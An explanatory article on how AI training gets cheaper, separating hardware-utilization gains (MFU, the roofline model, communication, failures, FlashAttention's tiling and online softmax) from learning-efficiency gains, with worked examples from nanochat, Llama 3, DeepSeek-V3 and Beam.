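# Faster hardware use and more efficient learning: two kinds of AI efficiency gain and their ceilings

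## What separates a faster computation from a more efficient learner?

An AI system acquires its abilities during training. A neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models, contains millions to trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, a computer runs examples through the network, measures the error in its predictions and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce that error. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the task is to predict each token from the ones before it. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, and each multiplication or addition counts as one floating-point operation (FLOP). FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs per second.

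Training can become cheaper in two ways. Engineers can get the same arithmetic done sooner on the same chips, which is a systems gain, or researchers can find a network or training method that reaches the same performance with less arithmetic, which is a learning-efficiency gain. A lower training cost doesn't by itself show which kind of gain occurred. Systems gains are limited by the chip's top speed, while the limit on learning-efficiency gains is unknown because nobody knows the least arithmetic that a given ability requires.

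### Chips, kernels and training time

Most AI training runs on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that perform thousands of small calculations at once. A GPU carries out each operation, such as multiplying two large grids of numbers, by running a small program called a kernel, which can also combine several operations. The chip's specification includes its peak throughput, the most FLOP/s it can reach at a given numerical precision (the number of bits used to store each number). At 16 bits, the peak is 312 trillion FLOP/s for NVIDIA's A100 and 989.4 trillion for its successor, the H100, according to *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023). For the newer B300, it is 2,250 trillion, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

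Real training runs fall well short of the chips' peak throughput because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. The usual measure of this shortfall is model FLOP utilization (MFU), which is the FLOP/s that the model's own arithmetic requires at the speed achieved, divided by the chips' peak FLOP/s. Some training programs discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* follows the common practice of leaving this repeated work out of the count. The peak must be the one for the precision in use, as in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026). That paper also warns about "GPU utilization", which often means only GPU busy time, the share of time in which the chip runs any program at all. It can stay high while MFU drops, because a kernel waiting for memory still counts as running.

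With these terms, one identity covers both kinds of gain:

**training time = FLOP needed / (number of chips × peak throughput × MFU)**

Learning-efficiency gains shrink the top of the fraction. Systems gains raise MFU or, through lower precision, the usable peak. Lower precision is a borderline case because coarser rounding can also change what the network learns. Buying more chips, or newer ones, raises the other terms and is neither kind of gain.

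The top of the fraction is approximately 6 × parameters × tokens, measured in FLOP. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) derives this formula. In the forward pass, when the network makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass, when the computer works out how to change each parameter, takes about twice as many, bringing the total to about 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

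### One run in numbers

One example is nanochat, a small open-source training program by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. His target is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2019, and he measures performance with CORE, a score that averages 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. The copy of nanochat's documentation that Mintlify hosts includes the log of a January 2026 run that beat GPT-2's score. The run took 16,704 training steps and used 4.33 × 10^19 FLOP over 10,949 seconds on eight H100 GPUs.

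The network trained on roughly 524,000 tokens per step, or about 8.8 billion in total. Karpathy had set the run to 12 tokens per parameter, so the network had about 0.73 billion parameters as nanochat counts them. Six times 0.73 billion times 8.8 billion is 3.8 × 10^19 FLOP, about 11% below the logged total. The rule of six leaves out some of the computation for attention, the operation by which a language model relates each token to earlier ones, and this omission probably accounts for most of the gap.

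Eight H100s have a combined peak of 7.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s. At that rate, the logged arithmetic would take about 5,470 seconds, or 91 minutes. The run took 182 minutes, so its MFU was about 50%.

To halve the run's time to 91 minutes on the same eight chips, Karpathy could double the MFU to 100%, which no real run reaches, or find a recipe that needs half the FLOP. At a fixed precision, a run at 50% MFU can become at most twice as fast by raising MFU, but the identity doesn't limit how far the FLOP needed can fall.

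In practice, the two kinds of gain are mixed together. The leaderboard in the *nanochat* repository ranks entries by training time, which doesn't by itself show where an improvement came from. The first four entries after the original GPT-2 took 3.04, 2.91, 2.76 and 2.02 hours. The drop to 2.91 came from 8-bit arithmetic together with a slightly larger network and less data per parameter. According to the documentation, each 8-bit training step is a little worse but much faster, so this entry changed both the top and the bottom of the fraction. Doubling the batch (the amount of text per training step) cut the time to 2.76 hours, and a new dataset cut it to 2.02, the largest of the three reductions.

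### How a local speedup shrinks

Kernel engineers often report how much faster one operation has become, and that number is nearly always larger than the effect on a whole training run. Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the conversion. If an operation takes up a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, then

**overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)**

If attention takes 30 milliseconds of a 100-millisecond training step, a kernel that makes attention three times faster cuts it to 10 milliseconds and the whole step to 80, an overall speedup of 1.25 times. Even if attention took no time, the other 70 milliseconds would remain, limiting the speedup to 1.43 times. With the new kernel, attention is only an eighth of the step, so making it three times faster again would save less time than the first improvement did.

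A learning-efficiency gain can avoid this dilution. If a better optimizer (the rule that turns measured errors into parameter changes) lets the network reach the same performance on half the tokens, the run needs half as many of every operation, including the slow ones.

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Measuring how much more efficiently a method learns requires comparing it with another method. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of a new method A′ over an old method A as the number f(C) for which training with A′ on C/f(C) FLOP matches the performance of training with A on C FLOP. For example, if the new method needs 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP to match what the old one achieves with 10^20, its CEG at C = 10^20 FLOP is 4. The CEG is a function of C because the gain may differ between small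 and large training runs.

The idea goes back to Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), who applied it to improvements made after the main training in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They looked through published tests for cases where a smaller model with an improvement beat a larger model without it. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller's gave an estimate of the gain, or more precisely a lower bound, since the smaller model had done better than the larger one.

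A CEG measures savings in FLOP, not time. Gundlach and colleagues give FlashAttention, a faster kernel for attention, as one example of an advance that saves time and energy without changing the FLOP count. Its CEG is exactly 1, however many hours it saves. A method can also lower both the FLOP needed and the MFU, and then its speedup is smaller than its CEG.

Effective compute combines the two sides by multiplying physical compute by the efficiency gains of the software that runs on it. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) described it as the compute it would have taken to reach the capabilities of 2018 by only scaling up the methods of 2012. The largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold over those years, and they measured a 25-fold fall in the FLOP needed to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy. They multiplied the two to get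 7.5 million, an estimate they labelled more speculative than the rest of the paper. They state that their efficiency figure leaves out lower precision, better GPU utilization and improved kernels.

The multiplication is valid because of that omission. Rearranging the identity gives a run's physical compute as chips × peak × MFU × time, so a systems gain already raises physical compute, the first factor. Counting it again as a software gain in the second factor would inflate the product.

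### Dollars and the GPT-2 comparison

People usually notice progress through prices, which combine several kinds of improvement. Hernandez and Brown cite a public contest, DawnBench, in which entrants cut the cost of training an image classifier to the accuracy of an older network, ResNet-50, from $2,323 to $12.60 in under a year, a factor of 184. By comparison, the FLOP needed for that accuracy had fallen about tenfold over four years. The drop in cost reflected cheaper chips, cheaper cloud rental and better use of the hardware, as well as better algorithms.

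GPT-2 is the best-known example for language models. Karpathy put its original training cost at about $43,000, based on 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips at $8 an hour each (quoted on Simon Willison's blog, 2026). The nanochat run of January 2026 cost about $73, a 600-fold reduction in seven years, or roughly 2.5-fold every year.

How much of the 600 belongs to each cause? Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, offers a split:

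| Cause | Guessed factor | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware prices | 6× | Dollars per unit of peak throughput |
| Optimizations | 2.5× | MFU and usable peak |
| Learning algorithms | 5× | FLOP needed |
| Better data | 8× | FLOP needed |

He chose the four numbers so that they multiply to 600. He writes that the breakdown "might be something like" this and that he did not check the details. The hardware factor is the best supported because it comes from a published trend of 30% more FLOP per dollar each year, though that is a general trend and not a comparison of the two machines. He split the remaining hundredfold among the other three factors by judgement. His "optimizations" are close to systems gains, such as parallelization, faster kernels and lower precision. If he is right, these contributed the smallest share, and the FLOP needed fell fortyfold.

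Better data doesn't fit neatly into either category. It lowers the FLOP needed, as a better algorithm does, but doesn't change the learner. Byrnes contrasts GPT-2's training data, pages that Reddit users had linked to, with the filtered educational text used for nanochat. Some evidence suggests that data has a large effect. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested old and new model recipes with old and new datasets. On what they call the naive reading of their result, most of the progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data engineering. On the *nanochat* leaderboard, switching datasets alone cut the run from 2.76 hours to 2.02. Neither result confirms a ratio of eight to five, but both make it hard to attribute the whole fortyfold gain to the learning algorithm.

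### The double-counting dispute

In the same essay, Byrnes objects to a much-quoted estimate by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Amodei uses "compute multiplier" for any innovation that achieves the same result for less money. With a multiplier of 2, a result that used to cost $10 million costs $5 million. He includes changes to a model's architecture and ways of "running the model more efficiently on the underlying hardware", and he adds that new generations of hardware have the same effect. He mentions a 2020 paper from his team that put algorithmic progress at about 1.68× a year, evidently the work of Hernandez and Brown, whose doubling time of 16 months comes to the same rate. He notes that this figure has probably risen since and leaves out efficiency and hardware, and he guesses that "the number today" is "maybe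 ~4x/year".

Byrnes could not reconcile this rate with the gains he could identify. A fourfold gain every year for seven years compounds to more than 16,000-fold. Allowing for a slower start, he takes Amodei to mean at least 3,000-fold, but he can find less than a tenfold gain from learning algorithms since 2018, excluding the adoption of the Transformer, which GPT-2 already used. Data and methods for handling longer texts might explain part of the gap. The rest would have to come from optimizations, which he does not believe can compound year after year. He guesses that they might yield a 20× gain over a slapdash first version, but utilization cannot exceed 100% and a number cannot take up less than one bit.

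So he suspects that the figure counts some progress twice. In his main example, a company runs its chips at 60% utilization, then buys more, and utilization drops to 40% because the larger cluster spends more time on communication. Engineering work brings it back to 60%. If the company went from 1,000 chips to 2,000, its useful throughput would rise from the equivalent of 600 perfectly used chips to 800, and then to 1,200 after the repair. Throughput has doubled, but someone who credits the company with both twice the chips and a 1.5× software gain would count a threefold increase. His other example is a new chip that supports lower precision. Engineers get training to work at that precision, and the price falls by a factor of 1.3, but a tally of hardware progress already includes the chip's higher peak performance per dollar.

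The objection's arithmetic is right, but it is less clear that it applies to Amodei. He was describing how fast the cost of a given capability falls, so repaired utilization and better chips both count. He uses the figure to estimate what a model like DeepSeek's should cost a year after its American rivals. A commenter pointed out to Byrnes that Amodei did not claim the rate had held for seven years, and Byrnes softened his wording but kept the objection. Byrnes also remarks that he has no experience training language models, while Amodei has seen a great deal of unpublished work. Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI finds the published estimates shaky but thinks they corroborate a rate of several-fold a year, including improvements in data. The two positions may therefore be closer than they look, since Byrnes treats data as a separate category and takes Amodei to be leaving it out.

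The error distorts a forecast when the forecaster multiplies a cost figure by growth in compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) multiplies 4.5× a year from larger training runs by 3× from better algorithms, so effective training compute grows more than tenfold a year. That product is valid because both factors refer to physical computation. Replacing the 3× with Amodei's 4× gives 18. But if a factor of 1.3 within that 4× came from newer chips or improved utilization, the growth in compute already includes it, and the correct product is just under 14.

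## What limits the speed of training on given chips, and how close do runs come?

A GPU keeps a network's parameters and intermediate results in memory chips beside the processor and has to fetch them before it can do arithmetic on them. Its speed therefore depends on both its peak throughput and its memory bandwidth, the number of bytes it can move per second. The roofline model combines these two specifications to give the highest speed any kernel can reach on a given operation.

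### The roofline model

The model needs one fact about the operation: its arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOP it performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Then

**attainable FLOP/s = min(peak throughput, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)**

On a graph of speed against intensity, this limit rises in a straight line and then becomes flat at the ridge point, where intensity equals peak throughput divided by memory bandwidth. Operations with lower intensity than this are memory-bound, and those with higher intensity are compute-bound.

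The H100 has a 16-bit peak of 989.4 trillion FLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so its ridge point is about 295 FLOP per byte. Suppose it multiplies two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices (grids of numbers) stored at 16 bits. Each of the 67 million entries in the result takes 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions, for a total of 1.1 × 10^12 FLOP. The GPU reads two matrices and writes one, at two bytes per number, which moves 403 million bytes. The intensity is about 2,730 FLOP per byte, far above the ridge point, so only peak throughput limits the speed.

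Adding the same two matrices moves the same 403 million bytes but takes only 67 million FLOP, one per entry. At an intensity of one-sixth of a FLOP per byte, the H100 can reach at most 0.56 trillion FLOP/s, less than 0.1% of its peak, however good the kernel is.

Dividing an operation's FLOP by its attainable speed gives the speed-of-light bound:

**shortest time = max(FLOP / peak throughput, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)**

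*SOLAR* (Huang, Damani and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses this formula to calculate the bound from a program's source code. It assumes that the GPU moves data and calculates at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the minimum time. The multiplication above needs at least 1.11 milliseconds. The addition needs at least 0.12 milliseconds, about a ninth as long, for one 16,384th of the arithmetic. A program that runs the two kernels one after the other in these minimum times has an MFU of 90%, although neither kernel can get any faster.

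Combining operations can make a program faster than the limits on its separate operations suggest. If a GPU multiplies numbers and does the next addition while the products are still on the processor, it avoids a trip to memory. Fused kernels such as FlashAttention save time in this way. Huang and colleagues calculated bounds for KernelBench, a collection of test programs for GPU kernels, and found up to 7.8 times more headroom when they allowed fusion than when they treated each operation separately. Processors also have limited space for numbers in use, so some numbers must be moved to or from memory more than once. Counting those repeated transfers made the bounds about twice as tight. A claimed speedup that beats a correct bound must involve an error, so these bounds are useful for checking kernels written by AI systems.

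### What keeps a large run below peak

Nearly all the arithmetic counted in MFU comes from matrix multiplications, but a training step also includes many memory-bound operations. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a technical report from NVIDIA, puts matrix multiplications at about 70% of execution time for Meta's Llama 3 405B and under 50% for DeepSeek-V3. A step that spends half its time on other work can't have an MFU much above 50%.

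The two models differ because DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers are divided into sub-networks called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. The model has 685 billion parameters by NVIDIA's count but uses only 37 billion for any one token. This saves a lot of arithmetic but splits the rest into smaller multiplications. When an expert processes a small group of tokens, most of the memory traffic comes from reading its parameters. At 16 bits, each parameter takes up two bytes and is used in two FLOP per token, so the intensity, in FLOP per byte, is at most about the number of tokens in the group. An expert that receives 100 tokens at a time on an H100 can reach only a third of peak throughput.

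The router also sends more tokens to some experts than to others. GPUs whose experts receive fewer tokens finish early and wait for the rest. According to NVIDIA's report, routing and reordering tokens adds about 9% to a layer's execution time even after optimization.

Communication between chips takes time in every large run. Llama 3 405B doesn't fit on one GPU, so Meta's engineers divided the matrices, the sequence of layers, the longest texts and the batch among thousands of GPUs. Each division requires GPUs to exchange data, and the links between distant GPUs are slow. In the cluster that trained Beam, a mixture-of-experts model from the company Reflection, links within a rack of GPUs were about 18 times faster than links between racks, going by the speeds in the *Beam Model Technical Report*. In a model like DeepSeek-V3, with experts on several servers, sending tokens to their experts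 and back can take up to 60% of training time before optimization, according to NVIDIA's report.

Engineers avoid some of this delay by having the GPUs calculate while data travels, but the exchange itself occupies part of each processor. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), by DeepSeek's engineers, reports that communication took up to 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800, a version of the H100 with slower links. DeepSeek also adapted the model to the network by limiting each token to experts on at most four servers. Reflection's engineers found a kernel that occupied so many processing units that it delayed communication. Replacing it with a faster one that left enough units free shortened each training step by 10%.

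Dividing a network by layers creates another kind of waiting. One group of GPUs holds the earliest layers and passes its results to a group with the next layers, and so on, like stations on an assembly line. The last group has nothing to do at the start of a step, and the groups ahead of it run out of work at other times. Engineers call these idle periods pipeline bubbles. They shrink them by cutting the batch into smaller pieces, so that several groups can work at once, and by giving each group several separate slices of the network. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the ratio of idle time to working time as

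**bubble ratio = (groups − 1) / (slices per group × pieces of the batch)**

With 16 groups, 32 pieces and one slice per group, the GPUs are idle for 47% as long as they work. Using four slices per group reduces this to 12%, but halving the number of pieces doubles the idle time. Meta faced this trade-off when it went from 8,192 GPUs to 16,384 and kept the batch at 16 million tokens. Each pipeline received half as much text per step, and MFU fell from 43% to 41%. Meta attributes the drop to the smaller share per pipeline, and larger bubbles are probably part of the reason. In DeepSeek-V3's training, bubbles took about 2 seconds of each 20-second step.

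### Failures and restarts

MFU usually describes a run while it is working, but large runs often stop because one faulty GPU can halt thousands of others. Llama 3's training had 466 interruptions in 54 days, mostly from faulty hardware, yet Meta kept effective training time above 90%. ByteDance reached 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs, despite 38,236 explicit failures, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Larger jobs fail more often. *TrainMover* (2024) cites Meta's figures of one failure every 7.9 hours for a job on 1,024 GPUs and one every 2.7 hours for Llama 3's job on 16,000.

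Beam's pretraining job recovered from 103 interruptions over 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs. Training typically resumed within 10 minutes, but it then took a median of 50 minutes to get back to 95% of its normal MFU. In 19 cases, the run crashed again before it had regained full speed. Reflection measured goodput, the share of total time spent on training steps that contributed to the final model, at 77% for the whole run, including 1.7 days when it used the cluster for other purposes. A relaunch with improved failure detection and other fixes raised goodput to 92% for the last fifth of the steps.

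Multiplying the 77% by the run's average MFU of 18% suggests that about 14% of the chips' theoretical capacity went into the finished model. The rule of six gives nearly the same answer. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters per token and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so the rule puts its training compute at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 13% of what 6,144 of these chips could do at peak in 21.9 days.

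### Published utilization and its denominators

Google researchers introduced MFU in 2022 with PaLM, a language model whose training run reached 46% on TPU v4 chips. The table compares that run with later ones, including a smaller project's run on older A100s, described in *EngGPT2* (2026).

| Model | Chips | Arithmetic in training | Peak in the denominator | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (2022) | 6,144 TPU v4 | 16-bit | 16-bit | 46% |
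| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 8,192 to 16,384 H100 | 16-bit | 16-bit | 38–43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2,048 H800 | 8-bit and 16-bit | 16-bit | 39% or 44% |
| EngGPT2 (2026) | A100 | 16-bit | 16-bit | 21% average, 31% at best |
| Beam (2026) | 6,144 GB300 | mostly 16-bit | 16-bit | 21% steady, 18% average |

DeepSeek-V3 has two MFU figures because its engineers counted the computation in attention in two ways. Attention uses only earlier tokens, so about half of the full grid of token pairs is unnecessary. Counting the whole grid gives 432 trillion FLOP/s per GPU and an MFU of 44%, while counting only the necessary half gives 385 trillion FLOP/s and 39%.

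The choice of peak has a larger effect. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits, where the chip's peak is twice as high, but calculated MFU against the 16-bit peak. Against the 8-bit peak, the same run's MFU is 19% to 22%. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) also uses the 16-bit peak for 8-bit runs and warns that the result doesn't measure utilization of the 8-bit peak. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) points out that this convention can produce an MFU above 100% with 4-bit arithmetic. An MFU calculated this way still measures training speed, but it doesn't show how close the chip is to its limit.

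Published figures can also be wrong. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a 288-GPU training job at NVIDIA that reported an MFU of 54%, among the best in the company's clusters. Hardware counters showed 26%, because the training program had overestimated the arithmetic in an unusual architecture. Across a group of large internal clusters, training MFU averaged about 20% over two weeks, below the 35% to 50% that Pedersen and colleagues consider healthy. That average is rough, because only about a fifth of the workloads reported MFU, but it suggests that flagship runs, at around 40%, use their chips better than ordinary runs do, even at the company that makes the chips.

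### From utilization to headroom

On the same chips and at the same precision, a run at 50% MFU can become at most 2 times faster, a run at 40% at most 2.5 times, and a run at 20% at most 5 times. At Beam's steady 21%, the limit is 4.8 times.

No real run can gain that much. NVIDIA calculates peak throughput at the chip's maximum clock speed, but under heavy load the chip slows down to limit power and heat. Matrix kernels also work in blocks of fixed size and fill incomplete blocks with zeros. Pedersen and colleagues found that this padding adds 2% to 3% to the arithmetic on average for large matrices of convenient sizes, and up to 9% in the worst cases. The chip performs this extra arithmetic, but it doesn't count towards MFU. Memory-bound operations, communication and bubbles take up more of the time, and engineers can reduce but not eliminate them.

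The best results at scale give a more realistic ceiling. ByteDance's MegaScale system reached 55% with a model of 175 billion parameters on 12,288 GPUs, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*. If 55% were possible everywhere, Llama 3's run at 41% could have been about 1.3 times as fast, and Beam's 2.6 times as fast. That ceiling may be too high for mixture-of-experts models, since MegaScale's model had no experts. But NVIDIA's engineers reached 1,233 trillion FLOP/s per GB300 in a benchmark with DeepSeek-V3's architecture, against about 470 trillion for Beam. The benchmark wasn't a full training run, and lower precision may explain part of the difference, but it suggests that Beam's run could have been substantially faster on the same chips.

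### Why utilization has stayed flat

In 2019, NVIDIA's Megatron-LM program reached about 30% of peak speed on a single V100 GPU. Five years later, Meta's training run for Llama 3 reached 41% on 16,384 H100s. These percentages understate what systems engineers achieved, because the 16-bit peak itself rose from 125 trillion FLOP/s on the V100 to 989 trillion on the H100. The speed per chip therefore rose from about 38 trillion to 400 trillion FLOP/s, and Meta's engineers sustained it while thousands of chips exchanged data.

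In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes compares the work of keeping utilization up to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, where Alice has to run to stay in place. He argues that this work took a lot of innovation, but that an outsider who sees the same utilization each year will credit all of the progress to larger compute.

New chips reopen the gap partly because memory bandwidth grows more slowly than peak throughput. From the V100 to the H100, peak throughput rose eightfold and bandwidth less than fourfold, which raised the ridge point from about 139 to 295 FLOP per byte. An operation with an intensity of 200 FLOP per byte was therefore compute-bound on the V100 but is memory-bound on the H100. Each generation also adds instructions for matrix arithmetic and data transfer, and engineers have to rewrite existing kernels to use them. When Reflection moved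 to NVIDIA's newest generation, its engineers found that an attention kernel gave incorrect results at the size they had chosen for part of the network. They switched to a more widely supported size after experiments showed no loss of quality.

Larger clusters also lower utilization because their links are slower, each chip gets a smaller share of the batch, and failures are more frequent. Utilization can be low on older hardware too. EngGPT2 averaged the same 21% on A100s, which had been on the market since 2020, while DeepSeek's engineers got about twice that from a mixture-of-experts model with the help of 8-bit arithmetic. The amount and quality of engineering work evidently matter a lot.

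### How much is left to gain?

Dan Fu, who leads kernel research at the cloud company Together AI, argues that AI isn't reaching a hardware limit and that much room for improvement remains. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he estimates that leading training runs such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 reach an MFU of about 20%, and that utilization is often below 10% when models answer users' requests. He thinks designing software and hardware together and training at 4 bits can improve performance by another factor of ten. He adds that today's models were trained on older hardware, so they don't yet show the effect of clusters of more than 100,000 new GPUs.

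His 20% is about half of DeepSeek's own figure of about 40%, but the two agree if he divided by the 8-bit peak. That is the right comparison for judging what the chip could do at 8 bits, and it means perfect utilization would give a factor of 5. A tenfold gain would need another factor of 2 from lower precision or better hardware. The large new clusters would add physical compute rather than make systems more efficient.

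Byrnes has doubts about compounding, but he guesses that a threefold gain may still be available on a fixed set of chips many months into a project, after engineers have made the easy improvements. Fu's figures are consistent with that guess. A run at 20% of its 8-bit peak can get at most five times faster at that precision. Even if engineers could reach 100%, growth of tenfold every two years, the kind of trend Byrnes rejects, would reach that limit in about 17 months.

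## How do fused kernels such as FlashAttention save time?

A GPU has a main memory on chips next to the processor and a much smaller, faster memory on the processor itself. An A100's main memory holds 40 to 80 gigabytes and delivers 1.5 to 2 trillion bytes per second. Each of its 108 processing units has 192 kilobytes of on-chip memory, and together these deliver about 19 trillion bytes per second. A fused kernel keeps intermediate results in on-chip memory between operations, while separate kernels write them to main memory and read them back.

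Suppose a network scales every number in an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix, adds a constant, and replaces negative numbers with zero. At 16 bits per number, three separate kernels move 805 million bytes, which takes an H100 at least 0.24 milliseconds. A fused kernel does the same arithmetic but reads and writes the matrix only once, which lowers the minimum to 0.08 milliseconds.

Compilers can fuse simple operations like these automatically. During training, however, the backward pass needs the intermediate results, so a fused kernel has to write them to main memory anyway (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022, *FlashAttention*). The FlashAttention kernel avoids most of this traffic by recalculating the results.

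### The score matrix

For each token, an attention layer calculates three lists of d numbers, called the query, key and value. To score a pair of tokens, it multiplies the query of one by the key of the other, number by number, adds up the products and divides by √d. The softmax function then turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising e to each score and dividing each result by their sum. The token's output is the average of the values, using these weights. A layer has several heads, which do this in parallel with their own queries, keys and values.

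For a text of N tokens, the three steps are

**S = QKᵀ / √d, P = softmax(S), O = PV**

Q, K, V and the output O each have N × d entries, while the scores S and the weights P each have N × N. In GPT-2, N is 1,024 and d is 64, so S and P are each 16 times as large as Q. A standard implementation writes S to main memory, reads it back for the softmax, then writes P and reads it back for the last multiplication. At 16 bits per entry, these four transfers move 8.4 million bytes per head. Reading Q, K and V and writing O adds only 0.5 million.

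The two matrix multiplications take 4N²d FLOP, or 268 million, so the arithmetic intensity is about 30 FLOP per byte. An A100's ridge point on the roofline is 156 even at its higher bandwidth, so standard attention is memory-bound and can reach at most about a fifth of peak throughput. Longer texts can't raise the intensity above d/2, because the arithmetic and the traffic both grow with N². If a kernel kept S and P on the chip and moved only Q, K, V and O, each once, the intensity would be 512 and attention would be compute-bound.

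### Tiling and the online softmax

One head's score matrix in GPT-2 takes up 2 megabytes, too much to fit in 192 kilobytes of on-chip memory, so FlashAttention divides the matrix into tiles. The kernel loads a block of queries with a block of keys and values, calculates their scores, uses the scores to update the output, and then discards them.

The softmax makes this difficult because each weight depends on the total for the whole row. GPUs also subtract the row's largest score from every score first, since e raised to a large number would exceed the range of the number format. Neither the total nor the maximum is known until the last tile. The online softmax, which Maxim Milakov and Natalia Gimelshein published in 2018, gets around this with running values that the kernel corrects as it goes. For each query, the kernel keeps a running maximum m, a running sum ℓ and an unfinished output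 O. Each new tile changes them as follows:

**new m = max(old m, largest score in the tile)**

**new ℓ = e^(old m − new m) × old ℓ + sum of e^(score − new m)**

**new O = e^(old m − new m) × old O + sum of e^(score − new m) × value**

After the last tile, the kernel divides O by ℓ.

Take one query and four keys, with scores of 1 and 2 in the first tile and 4 and 3 in the second. To keep the example small, let each value be a single number: 10, 20, 30 and 40. After the first tile, m is 2, ℓ is e⁻¹ + 1 = 1.368, and O is 0.368 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 23.68. The second tile raises the maximum to 4, so the kernel multiplies the old sum and output by e^(2 − 4) = 0.135 before adding the new terms:

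- ℓ = 0.135 × 1.368 + 1 + 0.368 = 1.553
- O = 0.135 × 23.68 + 1 × 30 + 0.368 × 40 = 47.92

The output is 47.92 / 1.553 = 30.86. An ordinary softmax over all four scores gives weights of 0.032, 0.087, 0.644 and 0.237, and so the same weighted average, 30.86.

The results agree because e^(score − 2) × e^(2 − 4) equals e^(score − 4), so the correction gives every old term the value it would have had if the kernel had used a maximum of 4 from the start. The method is exact apart from rounding. Dao and colleagues trained the small version of GPT-2 with three implementations on eight A100s, and all three reached the same perplexity, a measure of prediction error. Training took 9.5 days with the widely used Hugging Face implementation, 4.7 with NVIDIA's Megatron-LM and 2.7 with FlashAttention.

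Because tiles have to fit on the chip, the kernel reads some inputs several times. According to the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), FlashAttention's memory traffic and arithmetic still grow with the square of the text's length, while the storage it needs grows in proportion to length. The traffic is proportional to N²d²/M, where N is the text's length, d is the size of each attention head's vectors, and M is the size of the on-chip memory. For typical sizes, this is many times less than the standard method's N². Dao and colleagues proved that no exact method can improve on this rate for every size of on-chip memory. They also found that larger tiles reduced both traffic and running time until the tiles were 256 keys wide, after which other factors, such as arithmetic, limited the running time.

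### More arithmetic in less time

The backward pass needs the weights P again. A standard implementation saves them during the forward pass, which takes 134 million bytes per head at 8,192 tokens. FlashAttention saves only the final maximum and sum for each query, and the backward pass recalculates the scores and weights from Q and K, tile by tile. This adds one matrix multiplication to the six a head otherwise needs for both passes.

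Dao and colleagues compared FlashAttention with standard attention on an A100, using the dimensions of GPT-2 medium. Over the forward and backward passes combined, FlashAttention performed 13% more FLOP but moved about a ninth as much data, and it cut the running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, a factor of 5.7. Gundlach and colleagues describe FlashAttention as leaving the FLOP count unchanged, which slightly understates its computation. MFU normally excludes recomputation like this, so the whole time saving appears as higher utilization.

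The time saved also made it practical to train on longer texts. With FlashAttention, GPT-2 small trained on texts of 4,096 tokens in 3.6 days, less time than Megatron-LM needed for texts of 1,024. The kernel doesn't change what a given network learns, but training on the longer texts lowered perplexity from 18.2 to 17.5.

### FlashAttention-2 and 3

The first version of FlashAttention reached 25% to 40% of an A100's peak, or roughly 80 to 125 trillion FLOP/s, while well-optimized matrix multiplication reaches 80% to 90%. Because it had already greatly reduced memory traffic, the remaining losses were inside the processor. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) removed several of these losses and roughly doubled the speed, to as much as 230 trillion FLOP/s, or 73% of peak.

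The original FlashAttention kernel lost time partly to arithmetic outside the matrix multiplications. An A100 can perform 312 trillion FLOP per second in its matrix units but only 19.5 trillion in its ordinary ones, so each FLOP of rescaling takes as long as 16 FLOP of matrix multiplication. The original kernel divided the output by the running sum after every tile, whereas FlashAttention-2 divides once at the end, as in the formulas above.

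The original kernel also lost time by leaving processing units idle. It gave each head of each text to one unit, so a single long text with 16 heads occupied only 16 of the A100's 108 units. FlashAttention-2 also divides the text among units. Within each unit, it splits the queries among groups of threads, rather than the keys and values as the original did, so the groups no longer have to exchange partial results through on-chip memory.

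Dao then trained GPT-style models on eight A100s to see how much of the improvement carried over to whole training steps. The speeds are in trillion FLOP/s per GPU.

| Parameters and text length | Without FlashAttention | FlashAttention | FlashAttention-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, 2k tokens | 142 | 189 | 196 |
| 1.3 billion, 8k tokens | 72 | 170 | 220 |
| 2.7 billion, 2k tokens | 149 | 189 | 205 |
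| 2.7 billion, 8k tokens | 80 | 175 | 225 |

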